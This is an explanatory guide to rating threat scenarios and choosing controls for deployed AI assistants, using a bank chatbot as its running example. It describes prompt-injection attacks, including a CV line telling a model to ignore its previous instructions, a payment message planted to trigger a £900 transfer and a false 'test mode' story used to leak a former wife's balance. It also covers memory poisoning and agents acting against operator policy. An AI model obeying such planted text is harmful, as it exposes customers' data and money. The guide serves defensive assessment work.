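# How risk ratings for threat scenarios determine security controls for deployed AI assistants

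## Threat scenarios, risk ratings and controls: the basic ideas

A risk assessment of an AI assistant is a written judgement of what could go wrong once customers use it, how bad each outcome would be and how often it would happen. The organisation that runs the assistant uses the assessment to decide which protections to build, and sometimes to decide against a launch. "Assistant" here means a deployed product in which a language model (a program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time) talks with users and may look up data or take actions for them.

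The method is older than deployed AI assistants. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers systems as different as office networks and weapons. Most of its vocabulary still applies when the system being assessed is a chatbot in a banking app.

### The parts of an assistant

Suppose a bank's customer opens the app and asks whether the rent has gone out and how much money is left. The chat window, or user interface, passes the question to the bank's software along with a record of who has logged in. The software then assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt begins with the operator's instructions, in which the bank has already told the model to answer questions about accounts and cards and to give no investment advice. Next the software adds the assistant's memory, which consists of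 the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps notes from previous ones. It may also search the bank's help pages and add matching passages, called retrieved documents, such as the one on when standing orders leave an account. The customer's question goes in last.

The model takes all of this as one long text and continues it. The text doesn't include the balance, so the model first outputs a request for a tool, a function outside the model that the assistant can call. Ordinary software runs the account lookup, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model outputs an answer saying that the rent left the account on Tuesday and £412 remains. The interface displays the answer, and the software writes the question, the lookup and the answer to the logs.

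More autonomous systems have the same skeleton. An AI agent, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has it, typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. (NSA and CISA are the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

The bank probably did not build the model. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the research organisation MITRE, points out that training a model costs so much that most organisations acquire theirs. They have little means of finding out what risks come with it. The bank can design the rest of the chain itself, and small choices there matter a good deal. In one version of the lookup, the bank's software takes the account number from the login record. In another, the model writes the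 account number into its request. Customers would not notice the difference on an ordinary day, but the second version returns the balance of whatever account the model enters.

### Why ordinary software security does not carry over unchanged

The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Bruce Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a new standard, Signaling System 7, fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. He attributes many computer security holes to the same fault, mixing commands with data, and counts prompt injection among them. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, whether the user types it or it is hidden in material the model reads.

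Databases had a similar problem. Early websites inserted a visitor's typed words directly into commands in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases, so a visitor who typed SQL could read or alter everything stored there. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's words separate from the command so that the database engine can never run them as a command.

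In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. In one example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. Developers can make such attacks harder by training the model to favour the operator's instructions or by marking which parts of the prompt are data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated"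 in the way SQL injection can be. This argument from how models work is not a proof, but an assessor would be unwise to assume it is wrong.

Security engineers have long called a component with broad permissions a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer permissions tricks it into acting for them. How much damage this can do depends on the component's tools. David C advises assuming that prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. That is very little if the bank's assistant can only search help pages, but if it has the lookup that accepts any account number, the attacker can in principle read every balance in the bank.

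An assistant's output also varies. Its software commonly picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can draw different answers. A conventional program that rejects a wrong account number will reject it every time, but a model that rejected it in ten tests may accept it in the eleventh, or when the customer rewords the request. Kressel and colleagues argue that assessors who formed their criteria on traditional systems may miss threats for this reason. Testing a model therefore yields a failure rate, and a single passed test is weak evidence that the model will pass again.

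Harm can also occur without an attacker. A tenant might type in the landlord's account number and ask whether the rent has arrived. To answer, the model might look up that account and report what is in it. NIST, NSA and CISA call the more serious cases "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's policies or controls without direction from the operator or an adversary. Their guidance is mainly for developers who train and test highly capable agents, but they say it may also apply to those who deploy them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also covers harms from malfunction and unintended actions alongside attacks. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term in NIST's recent publications.) The older method can accommodate these cases, since the 2012 guide already lists human error and equipment failure as sources of threat.

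### The terms, in one example

A man wants to know his former wife's bank balance, and he knows her account number from payments they used to make. He logs in to his own account and tells the assistant that it is in test mode and should display the balance for her number. The bank uses the lookup that accepts any account number. The ratings below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
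|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A specific account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, under what conditions and with what result | A logged-in customer uses prompt injection to get another person's balance from a lookup that accepts any account number |
| Severity | How bad the result would be if the scenario happened | High: a man she has left can see her finances |
| Likelihood | How probable or how frequent the scenario is over a stated period | Medium: a few times a year |
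| Risk rating | The level or score that comes from combining severity and likelihood | High |
| Inherent risk | The rating before any control counts | High |
| Control | A measure that makes a scenario less likely, less harmful or quicker to detect | The lookup takes the account number from the login record |
| Residual risk | The rating that remains once controls count | Low |
| Risk appetite | The level of residual risk that the organisation has decided to accept | Low, wherever customers' data is at stake |

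NIST defines a threat scenario as a set of events, ordered in time, that come from one or more sources and end in harm. The order matters because one weakness may be harmless until someone has exploited another. In this case, the model can act on a customer's false story about test mode, and the lookup does not check whose account it opens. If the lookup were fixed, the false story would gain the customer nothing. A list of weaknesses would include both faults but not show how they connect. NIST adds that a scenario's narrative form makes it easier to explain to decision-makers.

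Severity, which NIST calls impact, includes harm to people outside the organisation. The leak may be serious for the woman affected even if it costs the bank almost no money.

Likelihood combines the chance that an event starts with the chance that it then causes harm. If 40 customers a year try to see someone else's balance and one attempt in ten works, the scenario happens about four times a year. NIST lets assessors use a frequency for events that are almost certain to occur within the period, and this will often be sensible for an assistant. If one conversation in 100,000 accidentally exposed a stranger's balance, a bank with 50,000 conversations a day would have a leak about every two days, even though any single conversation would look very safe.

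NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its framework for AI, uses the term "risk tolerance" rather than "risk appetite". Risk tolerance means the readiness to bear a risk to achieve one's objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level. Laws and regulators may influence it, and where no established guidelines exist, the organisation has to define a reasonable level.

Controls for assistants come in four main types:

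- A content filter blocks or flags messages to or from the model by their content, such as a typed demand for someone else's balance.
- Access control consists of rules, enforced outside the model, on what data the assistant can read and what actions it can take. The lookup tied to the login record is one.
- Output verification checks an answer or a proposed action against trusted data or rules before it takes effect, for instance by comparing a balance in a draft reply with the customer's own accounts.
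- Monitoring means recording and reviewing the assistant's behaviour in use in order to detect harm and respond.

David C would put most of the effort into safeguards that limit what the system can do and do not depend on a language model's judgement. The same kind of trick that works on a model can also work on a model-based filter protecting it.

### The assessment cycle

The work runs in a loop.

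1. Describe the ways the assistant could cause harm, each as a threat scenario.
2. Rate the severity and likelihood of each scenario with no controls counted, and combine the two, often on a grid known as a risk matrix.
3. Choose controls, beginning with the scenarios that rate highest.
4. Rate the scenarios again with the controls counted.
5. Compare the residual risk with the risk appetite, then accept it, add controls or refuse to launch.
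6. Monitor the assistant in use, and go back to the first step when something changes.

Once the bank ties the lookup to the login record, the former husband can see only his own balance through it, whatever he gets the model to do. The severity is unchanged, because a leak would hurt his former wife as much as before, but the likelihood of a leak by this route falls almost to zero. The same control also prevents the tenant's accidental leak. The former wife's balance could still reach her former husband if the assistant's memory mixed up two customers' notes, which is a separate scenario with its own rating. He may also phone the call centre instead of using the assistant. NIST calls this threat shifting, where adversaries respond to safeguards by changing their timing, target, resources or method. An assessor who re-rates only the original attack will miss this change.

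An organisation deciding whether to accept residual risk needs a real alternative to accepting it. NIST advises that when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harms are already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. David C says more mildly that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. Kressel and colleagues list other options for residual risk, including transferring it and planning for contingencies. Insurance would cover the bank's loss in the example, but it would not make the balance private again. NIST also notes that residual risk falls directly on users and other affected people, and asks providers to document it.

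Any assessment also goes out of date as the organisation adds tools, the developer updates the model or attackers learn something new. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of security that relies on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

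### Where the method comes from

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) replaced the 2002 edition. NIST wrote it for US federal information systems, and other organisations may use it voluntarily. It divides risk management into framing, assessing, responding and monitoring. During framing, which comes before the six steps above, the organisation decides on its method, its assumptions and how much risk it will tolerate.

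NIST meant the guide to be consistent with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so that organisations subject to both NIST and ISO/IEC standards would repeat less work. The broadest, ISO 31000:2018, gives *Risk management* guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. A revision had reached the committee-draft stage by January 2026. ISO/IEC 27005 applies the same general process to information security.

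NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) applied the method to AI. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, a definition adapted from ISO 31000. Its definition of residual risk comes from ISO's vocabulary of risk terms. The framework is voluntary and has four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies and responsibilities. Map, measure and manage correspond roughly to describing the risks of a particular system, rating them, and deciding what to do about them. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

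The 2023 text gives several reasons why risk is hard to measure. A developer and a deployer may use different metrics for the same model, and the developer may not disclose its metrics. Laboratory results may not match results in operation. Deployers may also overlook risks that arise from their own use and that the developer never considered. For instance, a developer's general safety tests would not reveal that one bank's lookup opens any account whose number it receives.

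## How to write a threat scenario that can be rated

The work starts with a diagram of the assistant, because following the data through it exposes faults like the bank's open lookup. The next step is to list what is worth protecting and who might cause harm, and then to write the scenarios.

### Draw the data flows and mark the boundaries

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists its elements as processes, data stores, the flows between them, and the external entities that interact with the system. In the bank's assistant, the processes are the software that assembles the prompt, the model and the account lookup. The data stores are the help pages, the memory, the account records and the logs. The customer is an external entity, and so is anyone who sends the customer money, because this bank lets senders attach a message that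 ends up in records the assistant reads. An assessor working from the design documents could easily leave the senders out. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises drawing the system as it actually operates, including how the software builds the prompt, which outside data comes in, what the tools can do and where a human has to approve an action.

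Next, the assessor marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data passes between parts with different privileges. A customer can type anything but cannot open the account records. The lookup can open all of them, so a boundary lies somewhere between the two. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides a healthcare assistant into eight zones of privilege. It treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are safe. This assumption saves a lot of work but is risky, because the bank's memory store would sit inside one zone and a bug there could still mix up two customers' notes. The prompt needs particular care because it mixes text from zones with different privileges. Microsoft's guidance treats the software that assembles the prompt as a security boundary.

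### List what to protect and who might cause harm

The same guidance covers assets before attacks. These assets include users' safety, their trust in the answers, private data and the integrity of any action the assistant takes. The guidance also recommends deciding early what the assistant must never do. The bank might decide, for example, that the assistant must never pay a new payee without the customer's confirmation.

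Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, separates business assets, such as information and processes, from the system assets that support them, such as software, hardware and staff. A customer's balance is a business asset, and the lookup that retrieves it is a system asset. A scenario needs to mention both, because raters need the balance to judge how bad a leak would be and the lookup to judge how it could happen.

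For each person who might cause harm, the assessor notes their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A customer's former husband knows the account number and some family history but is unlikely to bribe a bank employee, whereas organised criminals might. The assessor should also list customers who make honest mistakes, and cases where the assistant goes wrong without anyone manipulating it.

### Search for threats with STRIDE

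STRIDE is Microsoft's mnemonic for six types of threat. The examples suppose that the bank has now given its assistant a payment tool.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A thief logs in with a stolen password and asks the assistant to list recent payments |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | A contractor edits a help page so that the assistant gives out a fraudster's phone number as the bank's own |
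| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies asking for a £500 payment, and the logs hold the payment but not the conversation |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to see it | A customer gets another person's balance from the open lookup |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable to its users | A script sends thousands of long questions, and people who have lost their cards get no reply |
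| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A customer talks the model into calling a staff tool that cancels overdraft fees |

In Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, the assessor asks the six questions about each element of the diagram. This takes longer than asking them once about the whole assistant, but it finds more threats. For example, tampering with a help page could mislead every customer who asks about that subject, while tampering with the assistant's memory of one customer would normally affect only that customer.

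### What catalogues add

People using STRIDE will find only the attacks they can think of, so they also need a catalogue of attacks they may never have heard of. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), or ATLAS, sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are adversaries' aims, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. It now has monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies, including several banks, helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. After reading about one technique, poisoning an AI agent's memory, the bank might ask whether text planted in today's conversation could change what the assistant does next month.

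ATLAS also labels techniques by the evidence behind them. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. These labels are evidence that a route exists, but they don't measure how likely an attack is on a particular assistant. For example, memory poisoning cannot happen to an assistant without a memory, however many attackers have used it elsewhere. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) similarly note that so many threats are now on record that it is hard to identify the ones that apply to a specific design.

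Catalogue entries are also too general to rate. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* covers typed prompts, hidden prompts, and prompts triggered by a user's action or a system event. The effects range from harmful text to privileged commands. For the bank, that could mean a rude reply or an emptied account, and no single severity rating fits both. MITRE's narrower entry, *Indirect*, specifies the route as text or media that the model takes in from elsewhere, but it leaves the result open. Before anyone can rate prompt injection, they need to know what route it would take through this assistant and what would happen to whom as a result.

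Other catalogues have the same limit, including the list of top risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, and a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems that NIST (2026) released in November.

### Precondition, execution, final result

Nagaraja and Bahsi turn a general threat into a scenario by dividing it into three parts. The preconditions are what must already be true for the threat to occur. The execution is how the attack unfolds. The final impact, or final result, is the consequence.

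Suppose the bank's first draft reads "Prompt injection could lead to fraud." Rewritten in this form, it might become:

- Precondition: The assistant reads the messages that senders attach to payments, and the payment tool will pay a new payee without asking the customer to confirm.
- Execution: A fraudster sends a customer one penny, with a message worded as an instruction from the bank to pay £900 to the fraudster's account. The customer later asks what has come in this week. The model reads the message and requests the payment.
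- Final result: The customer loses £900 and may not notice for days.

People can answer questions about the rewritten scenario that they couldn't answer about the draft. The fraud team can estimate how many criminals would try this in a year, the product team knows how often customers ask about incoming payments, and testers can measure how often the model obeys such a message. The rewritten version also makes clear that the scenario fails if either precondition is false, and the bank can check both in an afternoon.

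### Attack trees

A fraudster may have several ways to reach the same goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed drawing them as a tree with the goal at the root. The attacker needs only one branch under an OR node but all of them under an AND node. In the small tree below, the goal is to take a customer's money through the assistant. The three main branches are alternatives (OR), and the steps within each are all necessary (AND).

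- Log in as the customer
  - Get the password
  - Take over the phone number that receives the login code
- Plant an instruction in a payment message
  - Send the customer a small payment with the message
  - The customer asks about recent payments
  - The model obeys the message
  - The payment tool pays a new payee without confirmation
- Plant an instruction in a help page
  - Gain the ability to edit the page
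  - A customer's question brings up the page
  - The model obeys the page
  - The payment tool pays a new payee without confirmation

The assessor gives each of the lowest steps a value and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an AND node is possible only when all its steps are, and an OR node is possible when at least one branch is. If the value is the attacker's cost, an AND node costs the sum of its steps and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. For example, if a stolen password costs £20 and taking over a phone number costs £300, logging in costs £320. The payment message costs a penny plus the time to find wording that works, so a bank that had spent its whole budget on login security would have left the cheaper attack open.

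Schneier recommends building a separate attack tree for each attacker goal and giving each tree to someone else who can add what the first person missed. This may take several months, and an attack may still be missing.

An attack tree does not replace the written scenario. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk formally define each attack in a tree as an unordered collection of steps. The three-part form also records the order of the steps and who gets hurt.

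### Scenarios without an attacker

The best-known case of wrong advice from a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but did not pay the refund.

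Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case doesn't show how often language models give wrong advice, but the reasoning about responsibility would apply to them too.

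None of STRIDE's six types fits this case. Nobody posed as anyone else, altered data or gained a permission. The three-part form handles it easily:

- Precondition: The chatbot can state refund terms that nothing checks against the airline's policy.
- Execution: A bereaved customer asks about fares, receives a wrong rule and buys a ticket because of it.
- Final result: The customer pays about C$650 too much, and the airline owes the money back.

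The assessor still has to decide what counts as one event. If 1,000 customers had lost the same amount through the same answer, the total would have been about C$650,000. The assessor could reasonably rate this as 1,000 small events or as one large event, but combining the severity of the large event with the frequency of the small ones would be a mistake.

Microsoft's guidance on AI risk describes three patterns of accidental misuse that suggest further scenarios. People may overestimate the system, as when a customer treats the assistant's view on a mortgage as an expert's. They may use an answer for a purpose it wasn't designed for, such as putting a spending summary into a tax return. Or they may accept a wrong answer because the design makes the error hard to spot. The guidance adds that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects, so advice that is reliable in English may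 be poor in Welsh.

### Common faults

A scenario is too broad if two competent people can give it different ratings and both be right. One may read "the assistant leaks customer data" as the leak of a first name, and the other as the leak of every balance in the bank. The remedy is to split the scenario by route or result until they have the same event in mind. If it is split into two hundred scenarios, each may look negligible, so it is sensible to stop when the parts would get the same rating and need the same controls.

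An assessor who works through a catalogue line by line can easily count one harm twice. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* covers prompts that get a model to reveal private data, including other users' information. The former husband's false story about test mode fits both that entry and prompt injection. The assessment may therefore list the same route and result under two names, which take up two places near the top. The assessor should keep one scenario and note both catalogue names beside it.

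If every scenario begins with a fraudster, a hacker or a dishonest employee, the assessor has considered only attackers. A quick test is to ask whether the same result could occur without an attacker. The balance leak could, because the tenant can trigger it by innocently asking about the landlord's account.

Shared causes are harder to see because they lie in the preconditions of scenarios that otherwise look unrelated. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the example of unchecked third-party content, which allows both indirect prompt injection and knowledge-base poisoning. Sorting the scenarios by precondition groups those that share a cause.

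Missing a shared step can distort the sums. In the tree above, both planted instructions depend on a payment tool that does not ask for confirmation. Suppose it would take three weeks to clean up payment messages, four to lock down the help pages and five to add a confirmation step outside the model. Choosing the quickest fix for each attack separately would take 3 + 4 = 7 weeks. An assessor who draws the shared step once can see that the confirmation step would block both attacks in 5 weeks. Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defence as an example of a value that assessors cannot safely work out branch by branch, because it fails the algebraic condition that would make equivalent trees give the same answer. The confirmation step would stop both planted instructions only if customers read what they confirm, and it would do little against a thief who has logged in as the customer and can confirm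 the payment himself.

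## How to rate severity and likelihood

To rate scenarios such as the planted payment message that costs a customer £900, the bank needs a scale for severity and a scale for likelihood. Each level needs a written definition, because "high" can mean different things to a fraud investigator and a product manager. Three levels are enough to show how this works, although NIST's guide uses five.

### Severity levels

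MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, part of a threat-modelling method for AI agents, defines low severity as a cosmetic or minor impact with no meaningful data loss, financial exposure or compliance violation. Its medium level includes degraded functionality, limited data exposure and minor financial impact. These definitions put different kinds of harm on one scale, but two raters could still disagree about whether £900 is minor. Specifying amounts and examples makes such disagreements less likely. The bank might write the following table, whose thresholds are all invented.

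| Harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Total loss under £5,000, and nobody loses over £100 | Total loss of £5,000 to £100,000, or one customer loses £100 to £5,000 | Total loss over £100,000, or one customer loses over £5,000 |
| Privacy | A stranger learns a detail of little use, such as a first name | A stranger sees one customer's balance or payments | Someone who could use the data against the customer sees it, or the data of over 1,000 customers leaks |
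| Safety | Brief distress | An injury or illness that needs treatment | Death or lasting injury |
| Legal breach | A lapse that the bank can correct itself | A breach that the bank must report to a regulator | A breach that could lead to a large fine or a ban on the service |
| Loss of service | The assistant is down, but phone and app work | Customers wait over an hour for routine help | Customers cannot block stolen cards |

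The money row has two thresholds because £900 is trivial for the bank but may be a month's rent for the customer. Safety is relevant to a bank because a violent former partner can learn from payment records where someone now shops. The severity of a loss of service depends on what else customers can use, so the same outage would be worse at a bank that had closed its call centre.

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, a scoring system for applications that predates language-model assistants, instead scores each kind of harm from 0 to 9. Four factors cover technical impact: loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (whether anyone can trace the attacker). Another four cover business impact: financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance and privacy violation. A privacy violation scores 3 for one individual, 5 for hundreds of people, 7 for thousands and 9 for millions.

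Counting the people affected is easy, but it gives the leak of the former wife's balance a 3 whether a stranger or her former husband sees it. Financial damage gets the lowest score, 1, when it is less than the cost of fixing the vulnerability, so a £2 million loss would score 1 if the fix cost £3 million. That comparison belongs in the decision about what to fix. OWASP encourages organisations to change the factors and options, and gives the example of a military application that adds loss of life. A bank would have to add safety as a factor in the same way.

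### Worst category or average

Most scenarios cause several kinds of harm, and the assessor has to combine them into one severity level. In OWASP's method, the assessor scores each kind of harm and averages the scores. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

The former wife's case rates low on OWASP's business factors. The bank loses almost nothing (1), its reputation hardly suffers (1), it has clearly broken the law (5), and the leak affects one individual (3), so the average is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Taking the worst score instead would give 5, or medium. On the bank's own table, the worst category is privacy, and the level is high.

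Averaging also makes the rating depend on how many categories the form contains. Suppose an attack exposes all the data in a system (9) but barely alters any of it (1), interrupts only minor services (1) and is fully traceable (1). The average is 3, just inside medium. If the organisation then adds a safety category, where the attack also scores 1, the average drops to 2.6 and the rating falls to low, even though the damage is the same.

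Rating a scenario by its worst category avoids both problems, but one careless "high" then decides the whole rating, and a scenario that is high only for privacy gets the same level as one that is high in every category. The method also works only if each level means similar severity across categories. If the legal team rates every reportable breach high while the finance team rates only losses in the millions high, legal scenarios will fill the top of the list.

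For an assistant that serves the public, it is usually better to rate a scenario by its worst category than by an average, because the harms often fall on different people. The bank's small financial loss does not reduce the danger to the former wife. The assessor can record the other category scores beside the rating and use them to order scenarios that share a level. An average makes more sense when the scores are several rough measures of the same harm.

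The choice between technical and business impact can matter even more. In OWASP's worked example, the technical impact scores average 7.25, which is high, and the business impact scores average 2.25, which is low. OWASP recommends using business impact when the assessor has good information about it. For an AI assistant, that information has to include harm to customers.

### Fix the unit before rating

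Suppose the assistant understates the fee for using a card abroad, and each customer who relies on the answer loses £4. The bank has 50,000 conversations a day, and one in 500 leads to this loss, so 100 customers lose a total of £400 a day. The severity is about as low as it can be for a single conversation, but customers lose £146,000 over a year, which counts as high severity in the bank's table.

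A likelihood scale may not make up the difference. Suppose this bank defines low likelihood as less than once a year, medium as 1 to 12 times, and high as more than 12. The fee error, which happens 36,500 times a year, then gets the same likelihood level as an error that happens 13 times. If the assessor rates the fee error per conversation, the rating does not reflect the £146,000.

A better unit here is all the harm one error causes until the bank corrects it. Likelihood then means how often an error like this enters the assistant, and severity depends on how long it stays there. If someone notices after a week, customers lose only £2,800 and the severity is low. The inherent risk rating ignores controls, so the assessor should assume that nobody is looking for the error, and a full year is a reasonable estimate of how long it would last. For the former husband's attack, a single leak is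 the natural unit, because each attempt is a separate decision by a separate person.

OWASP advises assessors to be cautious and rate the worst attacker and the worst impact. This overstates the risk if the likelihood also counts milder cases. If the open lookup leaks 100 balances a year and one of them reaches a dangerous former partner, assessors should pair the high severity with a frequency of one a year. They should rate the other 99 leaks as a separate scenario with a lower severity.

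### Likelihood from expert factors

When a bank has no data on a new assistant, it can rely on the judgement of people who understand the system and its attackers. OWASP's method divides that judgement into eight factors. Four describe the threat agent (the group most likely to attack), and four describe the vulnerability. The table shows scores for the planted payment message before counting any controls. Each score is one of OWASP's options, and the reasons given are illustrative.

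| Factor | Lowest and highest options | Score for the payment message |
|---|---|---|
| Skill level of the attackers | No technical skills (1); security penetration skills (9) | 5: advanced computer users |
| Motive | Low or no reward (1); high reward (9) | 9: £900 from each victim |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources required (0); none required (9) | 7: they need a bank account and the victim's account number |
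| Size of the group | Developers or system administrators (2); anonymous internet users (9) | 6: people who can log in to a bank account |
| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible (1); automated tools available (9) | 7: easy, since a fraudster can test it on their own account |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical (1); automated tools available (9) | 5: easy |
| Awareness | Unknown (1); public knowledge (9) | 9: anyone can read about prompt injection |
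| Intrusion detection | Active detection in the application (1); not logged (9) | 9: no logging counts yet |

The scores add up to 57, and 57 ÷ 8 = 7.125, which is high.

Scoring each factor separately makes experts explain their ratings. If the fraud team scores the motive at 9 and the product team scores it at 4, they can discuss the size of the reward instead of arguing over the word "likely". Averaging the scores is harder to defend, because no single factor can move the result by more than about one point, even if it makes the attack almost impossible. If testers discover that the attack works only in theory, and ease of exploit falls from 5 to 1, the total becomes 53 and the average 6.625, which is still high. An attack tree would treat these factors as steps under an AND node, where one impossible step stops the whole attack. OWASP also allows an informal method that would catch this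 mistake, in which the assessor looks for the factors that determine the result.

A contributor to OWASP's old wiki, trying to stop an edit war, explained that the skill factor rates the people one expects to attack. Skilled attackers score higher because they are more likely to succeed. Many readers instead take the factor to mean the skill an attack requires, so that more skill should mean a lower likelihood, and this has caused years of argument. Rating attackers' skill makes sense for a difficult attack, but the former husband only has to type a false story about test mode. He scores 1 and a professional penetration tester scores 9, which changes the average by a full point even though both could type the same sentence. OWASP's page now opens with a disclaimer that mentions the debate and points to more mature methods, including NIST's guide.

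A score of 7.125 also has no unit. It might correspond to ten thefts a year or a thousand, so nobody can check it against what later happens. OWASP suggests adjusting the scores until they match the ratings of a team of experts. This makes the scores more consistent but doesn't correct any error the experts share.

### The university assistant

*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply these factors to a language-model system. It describes a hypothetical university assistant that answers questions about courses and administration. Students can access general information, while staff can also access sensitive data such as students' gender and race. A filter compares each prompt with past injection attacks but misses new variations. The system logs what users do, but nobody monitors the conversations for attacks as they happen.

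The team rated prompt injection and training data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data a model learns from. The last row of the table is a recalculation.

| | Prompt injection | Training data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.75 (high) | 4.25 (medium) |
| Technical impact | 3 | 4 |
| Business impact | 6 | 7 |
| Average of the two impacts | 4.5 (medium) | 5.5 (medium) |
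| Risk rating | High | Medium |
| Risk rating from business impact alone | Critical | High |

Three factors account for most of the difference in likelihood between injection and poisoning. Any student with a basic account could attempt an injection, tools for finding the weakness already existed, and the lack of a robust defence was public knowledge. A poisoner would need expensive resources or full access, would find the weakness hard to discover, and could not know whether this university was vulnerable.

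Pankajakshan and colleagues concluded that a security team could put prompt injection first. Their ratings average the technical and business impacts, whereas OWASP recommends using the business impact alone when it is known. Under OWASP's rule, both risks rise one level, as the last row shows. Their order stays the same, so the conclusion about priorities still holds. However, a university that refused to launch anything with a critical risk would reach a different decision under that rule.

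The scoring also has some inconsistencies. The written analysis describes the data disclosed by prompt injection as minimal and non-sensitive, but the score sheet lists extensive critical data. For poisoning, awareness is "hidden" in one place and "unknown" in the other. Correcting these entries would not change any level, but the inconsistencies suggest that the decimals in the scores mean little. The study had no second group of raters and no incidents to compare its scores with, and it called for case studies of real systems. The assistant it rated had no payment tool, so a bank should not reuse its impact scores.

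### Likelihood from test results

Testers can measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, which experts can only guess. They plant the fraudster's message in test accounts, ask the model about recent payments many times, and count how often it requests the transfer.

A low success rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a success rate of 1 in 1,000:

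| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

In the last row, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.000045. A model that resists 99.9% of attacks will therefore almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 attempts. The expected number of successes is often more useful than the chance of at least one, because a bank can compare a figure such as ten thefts a year with its likelihood levels.

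Attempts are rarely independent. For example, 1 wording in 1,000 might work every time while the rest never do. A fraudster who sends one randomly chosen wording 10,000 times then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of any success, but one who keeps trying new wordings will probably find one that works and can reuse it for every later attempt. The same measured average success rate can therefore result in no thefts or thousands. Testers should report results for each wording and let some attackers adapt to the model's replies, as real ones do.

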